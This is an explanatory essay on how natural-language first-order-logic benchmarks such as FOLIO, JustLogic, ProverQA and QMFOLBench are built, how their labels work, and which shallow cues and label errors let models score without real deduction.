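# Designing natural-language first-order-logic benchmarks that resist shallow heuristics

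## What the benchmarks ask and what counts as a shallow heuristic

A natural-language first-order-logic benchmark is a set of test questions for language models. Each question gives a few premises and a conclusion, all in ordinary English. The model has to accept the premises as true, however odd they are, and decide whether the conclusion is True, False or Unknown given those premises alone. Researchers build these benchmarks to measure deduction separately from general knowledge, and because logic determines the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion.

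FOLIO, which a group centred on Yale University first released in 2022, is the best-known example. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes 487 stories with 1,430 conclusions in all, where a story is one set of premises together with its conclusions. Each English sentence has a translation into first-order logic, so a program can work out the label independently. People wrote all the stories, either freely, starting from Wikipedia topics (the WikiLogic part), or by putting words into ready-made logical templates (the HybLogic part).

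### Premises, conclusions and the three labels

First-order logic describes individuals (Tom, Beijing), their properties (being a wild turkey) and the relations between them (being located in). In its notation, WildTurkey(tom) means that Tom is a wild turkey. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) build longer statements out of shorter ones. Quantifiers let us talk about individuals without naming them. "All cats are mammals" becomes ∀x (Cat(x) → Mammal(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is a cat, then x is a mammal". "Some pets are not mammals" becomes ∃x (Pet(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x)), which reads "there is at least one x that is a pet and not a mammal".

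A few of these words have a narrower meaning than in conversation. "Some" means at least one and possibly all. "Or" allows both options to be true unless the sentence excludes that. An "if" statement is false only when the if-part is true and the then-part is false, so "if Tom is a fish, then Tom can fly" is true whenever Tom is not a fish. Most people find this strange, but several FOLIO labels depend on it.

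The central idea is entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion holds in every possible situation where all the premises hold. A single situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails, called a countermodel, shows that they do not entail it. Whether the premises are true in real life doesn't matter, so "All fish play the violin" and "Bubbles is a fish" entail that Bubbles plays the violin. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a program-generated benchmark, defines a valid argument the same way, as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are.

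A conclusion is labeled True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown if they entail neither. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), an audit of FOLIO's quality, calls these cases entailed, contradicted and independent, and some data files use "Uncertain" instead of Unknown. Each conclusion gets exactly one label only if the premises are consistent, because contradictory premises entail every statement and its negation.

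One of FOLIO's simpler stories has conclusions labelled True, False and Unknown. In the story, there are six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey, and four further premises rule out every type for him except the Ocellated. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore True, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False because a premise directly rules it out. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because the premises would hold whether or not he is one.

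Joey's case is labeled Unknown under the open-world assumption, which treats a conclusion as Unknown when the premises neither prove nor disprove it. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises do not establish is False, so the claim that Joey is a turkey would be False. Chen and colleagues classify ProofWriter, an earlier benchmark, as closed-world, so "False" there can mean only that the premises fail to establish the conclusion, while "False" in FOLIO means that they contradict it. The open-world assumption can also be stricter than common sense. In one FOLIO story, a premise places Beijing in northern China, but the conclusion "Beijing is located in southern China" is still Unknown because no premise rules out a city being in both.

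### James and his time management

A longer story shows how several steps combine. It comes from HybLogic, and Han and colleagues use it as a case study. Lightly reworded, its premises are:

1. Some employees who are good at time management do not exercise every week.
2. All employees who are good at time management are efficient in their daily work.
3. All employees who are efficient in their daily work perform better than others.
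4. All employees who perform better than others have more chances of promotion.
5. James does not have more chances of promotion.

The conclusions to judge are (A) that James exercises every week, (B) that James exercises every week and is good at time management, and (C) that if James does not perform better than others, he exercises every week and is good at time management. FOLIO labels A Unknown and both B and C False.

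Suppose James is an employee. Employees who perform better than others have more chances of promotion, and James does not have more chances, so he does not perform better. Efficient employees perform better, so he is not efficient in his daily work. Employees who are good at time management are efficient, so he is not good at time management. Each of these three steps uses modus tollens, which infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". If "James is not good at time management" were added to the story as a fourth conclusion, its label would be True.

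Conclusion B is False because an "and" statement fails when either half fails, and James is not good at time management. Conclusion C is an "if" statement with a true if-part (James does not perform better than others) and a false then-part (which includes his being good at time management). An "if" statement is false only in that case, so C is also False. Han and colleagues label C correctly, but their written explanation contains a mistake. After proving that James does not perform better than others, they call that same statement untrue. If it were untrue, C would have a false if-part and would be True.

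The only premise that mentions exercise is about some good time managers, and James is not a good time manager. Suppose he has a colleague, Ana, who manages her time well, works efficiently, outperforms others, has good prospects and never exercises. All five premises then hold whether or not James exercises, so A could be true or false and its label is Unknown. None of the labels depends on the premise about exercise. It is there as a distraction, and a hurried reader may well take it as a hint about James.

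All of this depended on James being an employee, which doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose he is a retired teacher who runs daily and plans his day to the minute. He has no chances of promotion, since he has no job. Ana satisfies the first premise, and the other general premises concern only employees. Every premise holds, yet James exercises every week and is good at time management. Conclusion B is true in this situation and false in the one where James is a badly organised employee, so by the strict definition B is Unknown. C and the added fourth conclusion are Unknown for the same reason. FOLIO's two False labels require an unstated sixth premise, "James is an employee", which most readers assume without noticing because the problem mentions promotion.

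The labels are correct if the sixth premise is included. GPT-4, the strongest model that Han and colleagues tested, answered Unknown to A, Unknown to B and True to C, and they counted only its answer to A as correct. But without the sixth premise, Unknown is also the correct answer to B. GPT-4 may not have recognized that a premise was missing, and its answer to C suggests it didn't. Still, a model that did recognize the gap would have lost the point for B, while a model that filled it from common sense would have gained the point.

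Other FOLIO problems have the same gap. Han and colleagues had annotators add missing background knowledge as extra premises during review, for instance that something located in a place is also located in any larger place containing it, but some gaps survived. In about 2% of the FOLIO problems that Brunello and colleagues audited, the inference works only with background knowledge that the text doesn't supply. Their corrected data, *FOLIO validation curated*, include a problem much like the employee one, in which all students who want a long vacation have summer as their favourite season, and a different James wants a long vacation. FOLIO labelled "James's favorite season is summer" True. The auditors changed the label to Unknown because no premise establishes that this James is a student.

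### Ways of guessing the label

A shallow heuristic is any way of guessing the label that does not depend on what follows from the premises. It relies on a cue, a feature of the item that occurs with one label more often than expected by chance. Such guesses can be right most of the time, and when they are, they count the same in a benchmark score as answers reached by deduction. The known heuristics fall into roughly five groups.

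The crudest shallow heuristic is to always give the most common label. FOLIO resists this fairly well. Its test set has 87 True, 78 False and 61 Unknown conclusions, so always answering True scores 38.5%, against 33.3% for guessing at random.

Wording can also give models shortcuts. If the writers of a data set tend to make False conclusions by adding "not" to true ones, a model can answer False whenever it sees "not". Names can also give away the answer. If the premises are about Ana and Ben and the conclusion is about Carl, Unknown is a safe guess without reading further. FOLIO's turkey story has this flaw because Joey appears only in the conclusion, so a model can get the item right by noticing the new name. Researchers have since demonstrated the name-matching weakness in practice.

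The number of rules in a story can also reveal the label, mostly in program-generated data. A conclusion that takes five rules to prove needs a story with at least five rules, while an Unknown conclusion can appear in a story of any length. Unless the generator controls for this, long stories will mostly have True or False conclusions and short ones mostly Unknown, and a model can do well by counting the sentences that begin with "if".

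World knowledge is harder to exclude. If a story leads in four steps to the conclusion "whales are mammals", a model that knows about whales can answer True without following the steps. Chen and colleagues tested for this by presenting conclusions without their premises. Accuracy was 40.0% on FOLIO, where chance is 33.3%, and 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of multiple-choice questions from the Chinese civil service examination, where chance is 25%. The LogiQA score is more than twice chance, but the FOLIO score is much weaker evidence of world knowledge than it looks, because always answering True earns 38.5% on FOLIO's test set. Han and colleagues instead read GPT-4's wrong answers and attributed about 5% of them to common-sense shortcuts. That count excludes shortcuts that happened to produce the correct label, which are the ones that inflate a score.

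Finally, a model can rely on familiar patterns or memorised items. "All nurses on this ward wear badges. Tom wears a badge. So Tom is a nurse" resembles a valid textbook argument, and a model that relies on the resemblance will answer True. The correct answer is Unknown, because visitors may wear badges too. A data set that contains only valid versions of the pattern won't expose the mistake. A model can also memorise an item and its label during training. Yale-LILY's *FOLIO*, the benchmark's public repository, contains the labelled training and validation items, and its description lists the test set as unreleased. GPT-4 did better on the WikiLogic stories than on the template-built ones, and Han and colleagues suggested that it might have seen similar texts with similar logic before.

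A heuristic is shallow if its answer doesn't change when the entailment does. Recognising a pattern isn't necessarily shallow, since somebody who sees "all A are B, and c is an A" and answers that c is a B has deduced it, however quickly. In the James story with the employee premise written in, deleting the "not" from the last premise means that James does have more chances of promotion. "James is not good at time management" then changes from True to Unknown, since people can earn good prospects in other ways. A model that relies on the conclusion's wording, the number of premises, or a general impression of people like James has no basis for changing its answer.

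### The earlier data sets and FOLIO's claim

Concern about shallow success predates FOLIO. Han and colleagues justify FOLIO largely by what they found lacking in four earlier benchmarks: RuleTaker (2020), ProofWriter (2021), LogicNLI (2021) and PrOntoQA (2023). Programs generated the text of all four. The table gives Han and colleagues' comparison. A "sentence structure" is a sentence's logical form, so "all cats are mammals" and "all squares are shapes" share one.

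| Data set | Items | Vocabulary | Sentence structures | Reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 500,000 | 101 words | 48 | 0 to 5 |
| ProofWriter | 500,000 | 101 words | 48 | 0 to 5 |
| LogicNLI | 20,000 | 1,077 words | 30 | 1 to 5 |
| PrOntoQA | 200 | not given | not given | 1, 3 or 5 |
| FOLIO | about 1,430 | 4,351 words | 76 | 0 to 7 |

Half a million items built from 101 words and 48 skeletons must repeat the same few sentences, so a model trained on them can learn the generator's patterns without learning logic. The objection to PrOntoQA is instead that its questions need only one rule of inference, modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q"), used repeatedly. The James story requires the backward step three times in a row.

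In the depth column, FOLIO's seven and RuleTaker's five may count different things. Han and colleagues describe FOLIO's figures sometimes as reasoning depth and sometimes as the number of premises a conclusion needs, and these can differ. For example, showing that James is not good at time management takes four of the listed premises but three steps.

Greater variety also makes a generator's habits harder to learn, but it does little about label frequency, and FOLIO's realistic subject matter lets models use world knowledge. Chen and colleagues rate ProofWriter as independent of prior knowledge and FOLIO as not. They also rate FOLIO's arguments as low in complexity. This seems to contradict Han and colleagues, but the disagreement is partly about definitions, because FOLIO's 76 structures are structures of single sentences, while Chen and colleagues mean the variety of whole arguments. Their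 own benchmark, JustLogic, does better by that measure but has no quantifiers, so it tests reasoning with "if", "or" and "not" but not with "all" or "some".

Han and colleagues want FOLIO to prevent high scores through "superficial strategies and shallow heuristics". Its large vocabulary, varied sentences and longer reasoning chains give reason to expect some success, but they don't measure it. FOLIO falls short of this aim wherever a model can beat the best constant guess without seeing the premises, or gives the same answer after an edit to the premises that should change the label.

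## Building the logical structure of a story

A writer who starts a logic story from scratch has to find a topic and keep the facts plausible while tracking everything that follows from them. Han and colleagues found this very slow, and the hardest part was inventing complex and varied logical patterns. In WikiLogic, the part of FOLIO written from scratch, most conclusions need one to five premises. In HybLogic, where the writers started from a finished logical pattern, most need five to eight.

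Fixing the logic before the wording also helps keep the label correct. If a designer has shown in symbols that certain premises entail a conclusion, any faithful wording of them gets the label True, whatever readers believe about the topic. The designer can choose the proof length in advance and attach several conclusions to one set of premises. HybLogic has about 3.7 conclusions per story and WikiLogic about 2.5.

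Templates make stories repetitive, and a shared pattern gives a model something to learn besides logic. Han and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model by today's standards, on FOLIO's training items. It scored slightly higher on HybLogic than on WikiLogic (63.5% against 60.7%), whereas GPT-4, which was given only eight examples, did much worse on HybLogic than on WikiLogic. They think RoBERTa had probably learned some of the templates' patterns.

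### From syllogisms to templates

HybLogic's building block is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and one conclusion, such as "All M are P; all S are M; therefore all S are P". M, the middle term, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion.

Each of the three statements in a syllogism can take the form "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B", which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The middle term, which both premises share, can come first or second in each premise. That gives four arrangements, so there are 64 × 4 = 256 types of syllogism. Only 24 are valid, and Han and colleagues used those.

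The 24 syllogism types are all valid only if their categories have members. For example, traditional logic lets us infer "some S are P" from "all M are P" and "all S are M". First-order logic doesn't, because "all S are M" is true when there are no S's, and "some S are P" is then false. Nine of the 24 types are invalid in first-order logic for this reason. A designer who takes labels from first-order logic can use the other 15 as they stand, but needs to add a premise such as "there is at least one S" to the nine.

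A story built from one syllogism is shallow, so Han and colleagues chained syllogisms together, using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next. "All S are P" from the example above combines with "all C are S" to give "all C are P". The finished story leaves out the intermediate conclusion, so the reader has to infer it. They then added "and", "or" and "if", which syllogisms lack. Human writers replace the letters in the resulting template with nouns, phrases or clauses.

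### A template worked through

Han and colleagues print one template as an example. Its premises are:

1. All M are P.
2. All S are M.
3. Either S or A.
4. All A are B.
5. All D are B.
6. No C are B.
7. a is either a C or a P.

The capital letters stand for categories, and the lowercase a stands for one individual. Premise 3 means that everything is either an S or an A. FOLIO's writing rules reserve "either … or" for cases where exactly one of the two options is true.

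Premises 1 and 2 give "all S are P". Premises 4 and 6 give "no C are A", since every A is a B and no C is a B. Everything is either an S or an A, so every C is an S and therefore a P. If *a* were a C, it would also be a P, but premise 7 allows only one of the two. So *a* is a P and not a C. The argument takes three syllogisms and two steps with "either … or", and it uses every premise except the fifth.

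The template has two conclusions. One of them, "a is an S", is correctly labeled Unknown, because all seven premises hold if the individual is an S, an M and a P, and also if it is an A, a B and a P but not an S.

The other conclusion is an "if" statement with the label True. Its if-part is that a is either a C or a D, and its then-part denies that a is either an A or a B. This label is wrong. Suppose a is a D, a B, an S, an M and a P, but neither an A nor a C. The premises hold one by one:

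- a is an S, an M and a P, which satisfies premises 1 and 2.
- a is an S and not an A, which satisfies premise 3 and leaves premise 4 with nothing to require.
- a is a D and a B, which satisfies premise 5.
- a is not a C, which satisfies premise 6.
- a is a P and not a C, which satisfies premise 7.

The if-part of the conclusion is true because a is a D and not a C. The then-part is false because a is a B and not an A. The premises hold in this case, but the conclusion is false. If a is instead an S, an M and a P and nothing else, the premises still hold, but the if-part is false, which makes the whole conclusion true. The premises therefore neither entail nor contradict the conclusion, and the label should be Unknown. Reading "either … or" as allowing both options wouldn't make the existing label correct, because when a is a D, it has exactly one property from each pair.

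Changing premise 5 from "All D are B" to "No D are B" makes the label correct. Then no C or D is a B, and anything that is not a B is not an A, so an individual that is a C or a D is neither an A nor a B.

The mistake is in the printed example, and FOLIO's released stories may not share it. At least one story with the same skeleton, which appears in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025), avoids it. The story is about another James, whose colleagues eat lunch either in the company building (S) or at home (A). People who eat at home work remotely (B), as do employees in other countries (D), but managers (C) never do. By the last premise, James will appear in the company today (P) if and only if he is a manager. So C and P are either both true of him or both false, whereas the printed template makes exactly one of them true.

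Assume James is an employee. If he is in another country, he works remotely, so he is not a manager and won't appear in the company. He therefore doesn't eat there and must eat at home. This makes him both an A and a B, so "either an A or a B" in FOLIO's sense is false of him. It is also false if he is a manager, because he is then neither. The template's second conclusion would be True of this James, so the version printed in the paper may be missing a "both or neither".

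Benchmark designers should run a solver, a program that decides whether a formula follows from others, on the template itself. A wrong label in a template can spoil every story that people write from it, not just one item.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, build the logic in the opposite direction and leave the people out. Their program, ProverGen, produced a benchmark of 1,500 items called ProverQA. It works like this:

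1. The program picks a goal and its truth value, say that f₃ is True.
2. It samples a rule that can yield the goal, say "if f₁ and f₂, then f₃".
3. A solver called Prover9 works out which truth values f₁ and f₂ need. Here both have to be True.
4. f₁ and f₂ become the new goals. For f₁, the program might sample "if f₅, then either f₁ or f₄, but not both", which yields f₁ when f₅ is True and f₄ is False.
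5. The program repeats this until the proof has the desired number of steps.

One of their items has the goal "Sawyer is a successful dancer". One rule is that if Sawyer has good dance skills and charisma, he is a successful dancer. His charisma is a stated fact, but his dance skills have to be derived from a second rule, that if he is a performer, he is either skilled at dancing or a musician, but not both. The story includes the fact that he is a performer. To rule out his being a musician, the program uses a third rule, that he is either a musician or a poet but not both, and the fact that he is a poet. The reader gets all of this in shuffled order and has to work forward from the fact that Sawyer is a poet to conclude that he is not a musician, then that he has good dance skills, and finally that he is a successful dancer.

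Qi and colleagues argue that building forwards from premises tends to produce facts that don't belong together. Their example is Sawyer, who is a poet, comes from Mars and is a large, fluffy Maine Coon cat. This is a fair complaint about drawing facts at random. It applies less to HybLogic's templates, which also build forwards but are designed so that each syllogism feeds into the next. The clearer advantage of starting from the goal is that every rule in the core of the story is used to reach it.

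JustLogic also starts from the goal, but Chen and colleagues need no solver for this stage. Their program picks a conclusion and then one of seven argument forms that can support it, such as modus tollens or "p or q; not p; therefore q". It then turns some of the premises into conclusions that need support of their own. Because each form is valid, a proof made of them is valid too. Neither method guarantees that the finished items are free of cues, since the order in which a program samples labels and rules can create statistical patterns.

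If the proof uses every premise, the reader never has to decide which ones to ignore. HybLogic comes close to this, since its stories have 5.8 premises on average and most of its conclusions need at least five. Qi and colleagues add distractors, premises the proof doesn't need, so that the reader has to make that decision.

Some of their distractors are about somebody else. In Sawyer's story, "Alice is a poet" shares a word with the relevant premise but has no bearing on Sawyer. Other distractors look useful for the proof but can't be applied. Sawyer's story includes the rule that everyone who either practises waltz or masters tango, but not both, has good dance skills. The proof needs good dance skills, so a reader working back from the goal will try this rule, but no premise establishes whether Sawyer does either dance.

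Dead-end rules are the more useful kind because a model has to check whether the waltz rule applies, whereas it can discard Alice by matching names. They are also riskier, because a badly chosen one could open a second route to the goal or contradict the other premises. Qi and colleagues therefore run Prover9 again on the complete story, including the distractors, to confirm the label.

### Counting steps, premises and structures

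Designers describe difficulty with numbers that look comparable and mostly aren't.

| Benchmark | Measure | Values |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Reasoning depth | 0 to 7, most often 4 |
| FOLIO | Premises needed for most conclusions | 1 to 5 in WikiLogic, 5 to 8 in HybLogic |
| FOLIO | Distinct sentence structures | 76 |
| ProverQA | Length of the reasoning chain | 1–2 (easy), 3–5 (medium), 6–9 (hard) |
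| JustLogic | Argument forms in the whole proof | 1 to 7 |

In FOLIO, 28.7% of the conclusions have a depth of five or more. Depth ranges from zero to seven and the number of premises needed from one to eight, which would fit together if each step brought in one new premise. *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* does not separate the two measures and reports the premise ranges of one to five and five to eight as "reasoning steps".

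ProverQA's chain lengths also need careful interpretation. Qi and colleagues print an example from the hard set whose proof has five steps, although the hard set is supposed to start at six. Either the printed proof merges some steps or the program counts them differently. A generator's count also covers only the proof it built, so if the premises allow a shorter one, the count overstates the item's difficulty.

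Chen and colleagues instead count the argument forms in the whole proof, including side branches, and call this number the proof size. Suppose a conclusion follows in one step from p and q together, and p and q each take one step to prove. The proof size is three, but the longest chain is two steps because the proofs of p and q don't depend on each other.

JustLogic has 7,000 items, 1,000 for each proof size from one to seven, and in 58.8% of them the longest chain is shorter than the proof size. The two numbers always agree at sizes one and two, so the share among larger proofs is about 82%. At size seven, the longest chain averages 4.67 steps, and only 21 of the 1,000 items have a seven-step chain. Reading "size seven" as "seven steps deep" therefore overestimates the sequential reasoning required. A branching proof still takes effort, but of a different kind, because a reader has to keep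 both results in mind. Proof size and longest chain are so closely correlated (0.89) that Chen and colleagues could not tell from models' errors which one matters more.

Depth doesn't measure variety, and FOLIO's count of 76 sentence structures measures only part of it. Han and colleagues give two breakdowns of this count: 51 for WikiLogic and 25 for HybLogic in one place, and 53 and 33 in another. The first pair adds up to 76, which would mean the two parts share no structures. That is hard to believe because "all A are B" is such a common structure. The second pair adds up to 86, which would allow for ten shared structures.

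In both versions, HybLogic has fewer sentence structures although its conclusions take more premises, because its templates make the argument long and keep each sentence simple. Measured by sentence structures, HybLogic would be the less varied part even if every story in it had a different argument. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list FOLIO's 76 sentence structures as its number of argument structures, next to an infinity sign for JustLogic. This compares the sentence structures found in FOLIO with the argument structures that JustLogic's generator could produce in principle. A count of distinct whole arguments in the released items would be more informative for both benchmarks.

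### Setting depth and width separately

If a generator draws rules at random until the proof is long enough, its longer items will usually also have more "and"s, "or"s and side branches, so nobody can tell whether proof length or one of these other features caused a model to fail. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, criticize earlier benchmarks, including FOLIO and ProverQA, for this problem. Their generator takes depth and width as separate inputs. To make this manageable, they allow only one-place predicates, which describe a property of a single thing, such as "is trained", and no relations such as "is located in".

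The generator starts with a plain chain of rules, and the number of rules is the depth. At depth two, the chain might be "every volunteer is trained" and "everyone who is trained is on the opening rota". Next it widens the chain. Each time, it picks a rule at random and adds a new property, either to the if-part with "and" or to the then-part with "or". The number of additions is the width. Two additions could turn the chain into this:

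- Every volunteer is trained or on probation.
- Everyone who is trained and has a key is on the opening rota.

Together, the two rules entail that every volunteer who has a key is on the opening rota or on probation. Zheng and colleagues call this the implicit rule. Its if-part collects the properties that no rule leads to, and its then-part collects the properties that no rule starts from. Deriving it takes every rule in the chain, because removing any one breaks the chain. A depth of 20 in their benchmark therefore means that the derivation needs 20 rules and cannot be shortened.

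The implicit rule also supplies the conclusions. The generator states part of it as facts and asks about the rest. With a volunteer called Rosa, the items could look like this:

| Added facts | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa is a volunteer and is not on probation. | If Rosa has a key, she is on the opening rota. | True |
| Rosa is a volunteer and is not on probation. | Rosa has a key and is not on the opening rota. | False |
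| Rosa is a volunteer and has a key. | Rosa is on the opening rota. | Unknown |
| Rosa is a volunteer and is on the opening rota. | Rosa has a key. | Unknown |

In the third row, Rosa may be on probation instead. In the fourth, a reader may be tempted to apply the rule in reverse. Both are good Unknown items because everything in the conclusion also appears in the premises. But True conclusions are "if" statements and False ones are "and" statements. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues print, the True conclusion also has the form "for every … if … then", and the False one begins "there exists". A model could use this pattern to do well without reading the premises.

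The generator makes a distractor by copying a rule and swapping one property for a new one, as in "everyone who is trained and owns a bicycle is on the opening rota", or by linking an existing property to between one and four new ones. Adding an "every" rule like the bicycle one cannot change the label, because nothing else in the story mentions bicycles. We can always suppose that nobody owns one, so every earlier countermodel still works. Rules with "some" are less safe. For example, "some trained people juggle" entails that there are trained people, which may settle a conclusion that was Unknown. The generator therefore needs its final check, which translates the finished English text back into logic and has a solver work out the label again.

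The resulting benchmark, QMFOLBench, uses depths of 5, 10, 15 and 20, so even the shallowest items have five rules in a row. It uses the same four widths and 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractors. With three labels, four topics and three items for each combination, it has 2,880 items. A researcher can compare depth 5 with depth 20 at the same width and number of distractors, which neither FOLIO nor ProverQA allows.

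The restriction to one-place predicates helps with labelling, because a solver can in principle always settle whether a conclusion follows from the premises. In full first-order logic, it may search forever when the conclusion doesn't follow. But the restriction also rules out much of what FOLIO's writers use. "Located in" and "member of the same family" are relations between two things, and reasoning with them takes rules that one-place predicates can't express, such as the one FOLIO's annotators added about places within larger places. Zheng and colleagues expect their method to extend to relations, but for now the benchmark with the finest control over difficulty covers only a small part of first-order logic.

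## Putting the logic into words: people, templates and language models

Once the logical structure is finished, it has to be written in English, and its label stays correct only if the sentences mean the same thing as the formulas. People can write the sentences, a program can insert ready-made sentences into fixed phrases, or a language model can translate the formulas. These methods differ greatly in cost, and each tends to leave its own kind of cue in the text.

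### Writing by hand

For WikiLogic, Han and colleagues had annotators click Wikipedia's random-article link until a page suggested a topic. The annotators then wrote a plausible story without a template, drawing on real-world knowledge. They also wrote the conclusions and a formula for every sentence.

One of these stories includes the premises that *Cerura vinula* is a moth, that a moth is not a butterfly and that butterflies have thin antennae. "*Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae" is Unknown, because no premise describes the antennae of moths. GPT-4 answered True. It may have reasoned badly from the butterfly premise or relied on the fact that many moths have feathery antennae. We can't tell which from the answer, and stories based on an encyclopedia often have this problem.

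HybLogic's annotators had to fill their templates with realistic situations. In the story about James and his time management, for instance, "efficient in dealing with daily work" replaces a single letter.

FOLIO's annotators were students and researchers with native or near-native English who had studied first-order logic, either in a course or on their own, and who attended several training sessions. Only specialists in language processing checked the English, and only specialists in logic checked the formulas. The project took 980 hours, an average of about two hours per story, or 40 minutes per conclusion. That makes FOLIO hard to enlarge, and hard to replace if its items leak into training data.

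The two parts of FOLIO read differently:

| | WikiLogic | HybLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 304 | 183 |
| Premises and conclusions | 2,106 | 1,736 |
| Average words per sentence | 8.50 | 11.52 |
| Different words used | 3,250 | 1,902 |

By these averages, HybLogic contains about 20,000 words of text and WikiLogic about 18,000, yet HybLogic uses about 40% fewer different words. One likely reason is that a chain of syllogisms has to mention each linking category at least twice, and in HybLogic these categories are often long phrases. Random Wikipedia pages also supply names of species, cities and athletes that office stories don't need. HybLogic has fewer sentence structures too. Han and colleagues argue that templates add to the writers' creativity, since people can express the same template in many ways, but this may be true only of the arguments and not of the wording.

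### Keeping the facts true and the wording clear

Han and colleagues then read every story for factual errors and prejudice, and found at least one problem in 39.2% of them. They rewrote stories that conflicted with established scientific, historical or legal facts, and removed those with strongly opinionated language or gender, racial or class bias. They kept generalisations that people accept despite exceptions, such as "Tigers eat other animals", although a formula about all tigers also covers newborn cubs that have only drunk milk.

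Other generalisations were too sweeping to keep, so the reviewers narrowed them with phrases like "that Dan knows". For example, "All science fiction that Dan knows comes from an imaginative process" is easier to believe than the same claim about all science fiction. But the narrower premise applies to a book only if Dan knows it. If a story adds only that *Dune* is science fiction, it doesn't follow that *Dune* comes from an imaginative process. Writers who use this device therefore need to state that Dan knows the book, or they leave the same kind of gap as in the story about James, where no premise made him an employee.

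Another drawback of factual premises is that they tie a story's labels to real-world truth. True premises can only entail true statements, so if all of a story's premises are facts, every conclusion labelled True is true in the real world and every conclusion labelled False is false. Only the Unknown conclusions can be either. This link follows from the logic, whatever the writers' habits, although Chen and colleagues attribute it in FOLIO to a human bias towards answers that match the facts. Correcting the facts in so many stories probably made FOLIO easier for a model that knows a lot and reasons little. The problem is smaller in stories about invented people such as James, because there are no facts about them to know.

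The reviewers also wrote rules to remove ambiguity, mostly about "or". A plain "A or B" allows both options, unlike "either … or". Writers add "or both" when the context or the facts make this important. Otherwise they leave it out because it sounds stilted, and rely on the language model to infer the meaning. The choice of meaning can change the label. Suppose the premises are that Lena is free on Monday or Tuesday and that she is free on Monday. "Lena is free on Tuesday" is Unknown if "or" allows both days, and False if it doesn't.

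Their other advice is mostly about sounding natural, such as preferring "Some A is B" to "there exists an A such that A is B". The hardest case was "both or neither", and they settled on sentences like "Each morning, John either works out and stretches, or he does neither". Han and colleagues accept that such rules limit the variety of the language.

### Inserting ready-made sentences

In JustLogic, Chen and colleagues get their English almost for free. Each letter in their argument structures stands for a whole statement, so a program only has to put a sentence in its place and wrap it in a suitable phrase. They prepared 50 such phrases, their expression templates, for four logical forms:

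| Logical form | Sample phrase | Number of phrases |
|---|---|---|
| x | The claim that x holds true. | 16 |
| not x | The claim that x does not reflect reality. | 15 |
| if x then y | Once we know that x, we also know that y. | 11 |
| x or y | It is a fact that either x or y. | 8 |

The program fills x and y at random with sentences from *GenericsKB* (2020), a collection of general statements, such as "Tigers are striped", that somebody once thought worth writing down. The version that Chen and colleagues use has 1,020,868 sentences. One of their items, slightly reworded, has these premises:

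- Either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

"Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is True because it follows whichever half of the first premise holds. Each inserted sentence makes sense on its own, though the sentences aren't sensibly connected. The label happens to match reality here, but in another item "doors are solids" is labelled False. The label depends only on the argument's structure, so knowing about doors or fertilizers doesn't help on average.

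Linguists disagree about what general statements like "Tigers are striped" mean, for example whether a single stripeless tiger would make that statement false. JustLogic avoids this question because its logic treats each sentence as an indivisible unit.

Chen and colleagues consider JustLogic's language as complex as that of benchmarks written by people, but their two comparisons with FOLIO are weak evidence. JustLogic has a vocabulary of 10,557 words against FOLIO's 4,351, and it scores 20.55 against 18.75 on a standard reading-difficulty test. However, JustLogic has 7,000 items and FOLIO has 487 stories, and a larger body of text usually contains more distinct words. The reading test is based on sentence length and syllables, so padding a sentence with "the claim that … does not reflect reality" raises the score. FOLIO's score is also hard to reconcile with its average sentence length of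 about ten words, because a score that high would require roughly 2.6 syllables per word.

The main risk with fixed phrases is that a model can learn them. Chen and colleagues found that the phrase around a JustLogic conclusion, or the lack of one, strongly predicts the label. Some phrases also express the logic poorly. One premise begins "One may reasonably assume that if", which literally means only that an assumption is reasonable, although the program treats the "if" statement as a fact. Another is "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly", which the program treats as a simple negation. GPT-4o took it as a report about people's beliefs and drew no conclusion about roses. That was wrong, since "mistakenly" implies that the belief is false, but it was more an error of reading than of deduction.

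Even "either … or" is inclusive in JustLogic but exclusive in FOLIO. Suppose p or q holds, p implies r, and q implies s. Then at least one of r and s holds, so JustLogic labels "either r or s" True. Under FOLIO's convention the label would be Unknown, because r and s might both hold.

### Translating with a language model

Qi and colleagues wanted more natural text than phrases can give, without paying for annotators. ProverGen first draws a name from public lists of baby and pet names and a keyword from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, because language models without such guidance tend to write similar stories. It then prompts Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a background story of at most 150 words about a character with that name.

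The story only supplies ideas for the wording and doesn't appear in the printed items. The model then receives the formulas one at a time and must replace each placeholder with a property of at most five words. It may not use "not", reuse a property, or choose a new one with a similar meaning. The prompt includes earlier translations to keep the wording consistent.

The model writes each rule in a universal and an individual version. For example, the prompt pairs "All playful cats are fluffy and love attention" with "If Moriarty is playful, then he is both fluffy and loves attention", where Moriarty is a cat. The item uses the universal version if the model judges that it fits common sense, and the individual version otherwise. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" fails this test, so the rule applies only to Sawyer. The Moriarty example sets a low standard, since hairless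 cats can be playful too.

Choosing the individual version avoids absurd generalisations, but it also removes the "all" from the rule. In Sawyer's story, the three rules in the proof are about Sawyer alone, and the only "everyone" rule is the distractor about waltz and tango. Solving the item therefore requires no reasoning about "all" or "some", although ProverQA is a benchmark for first-order logic.

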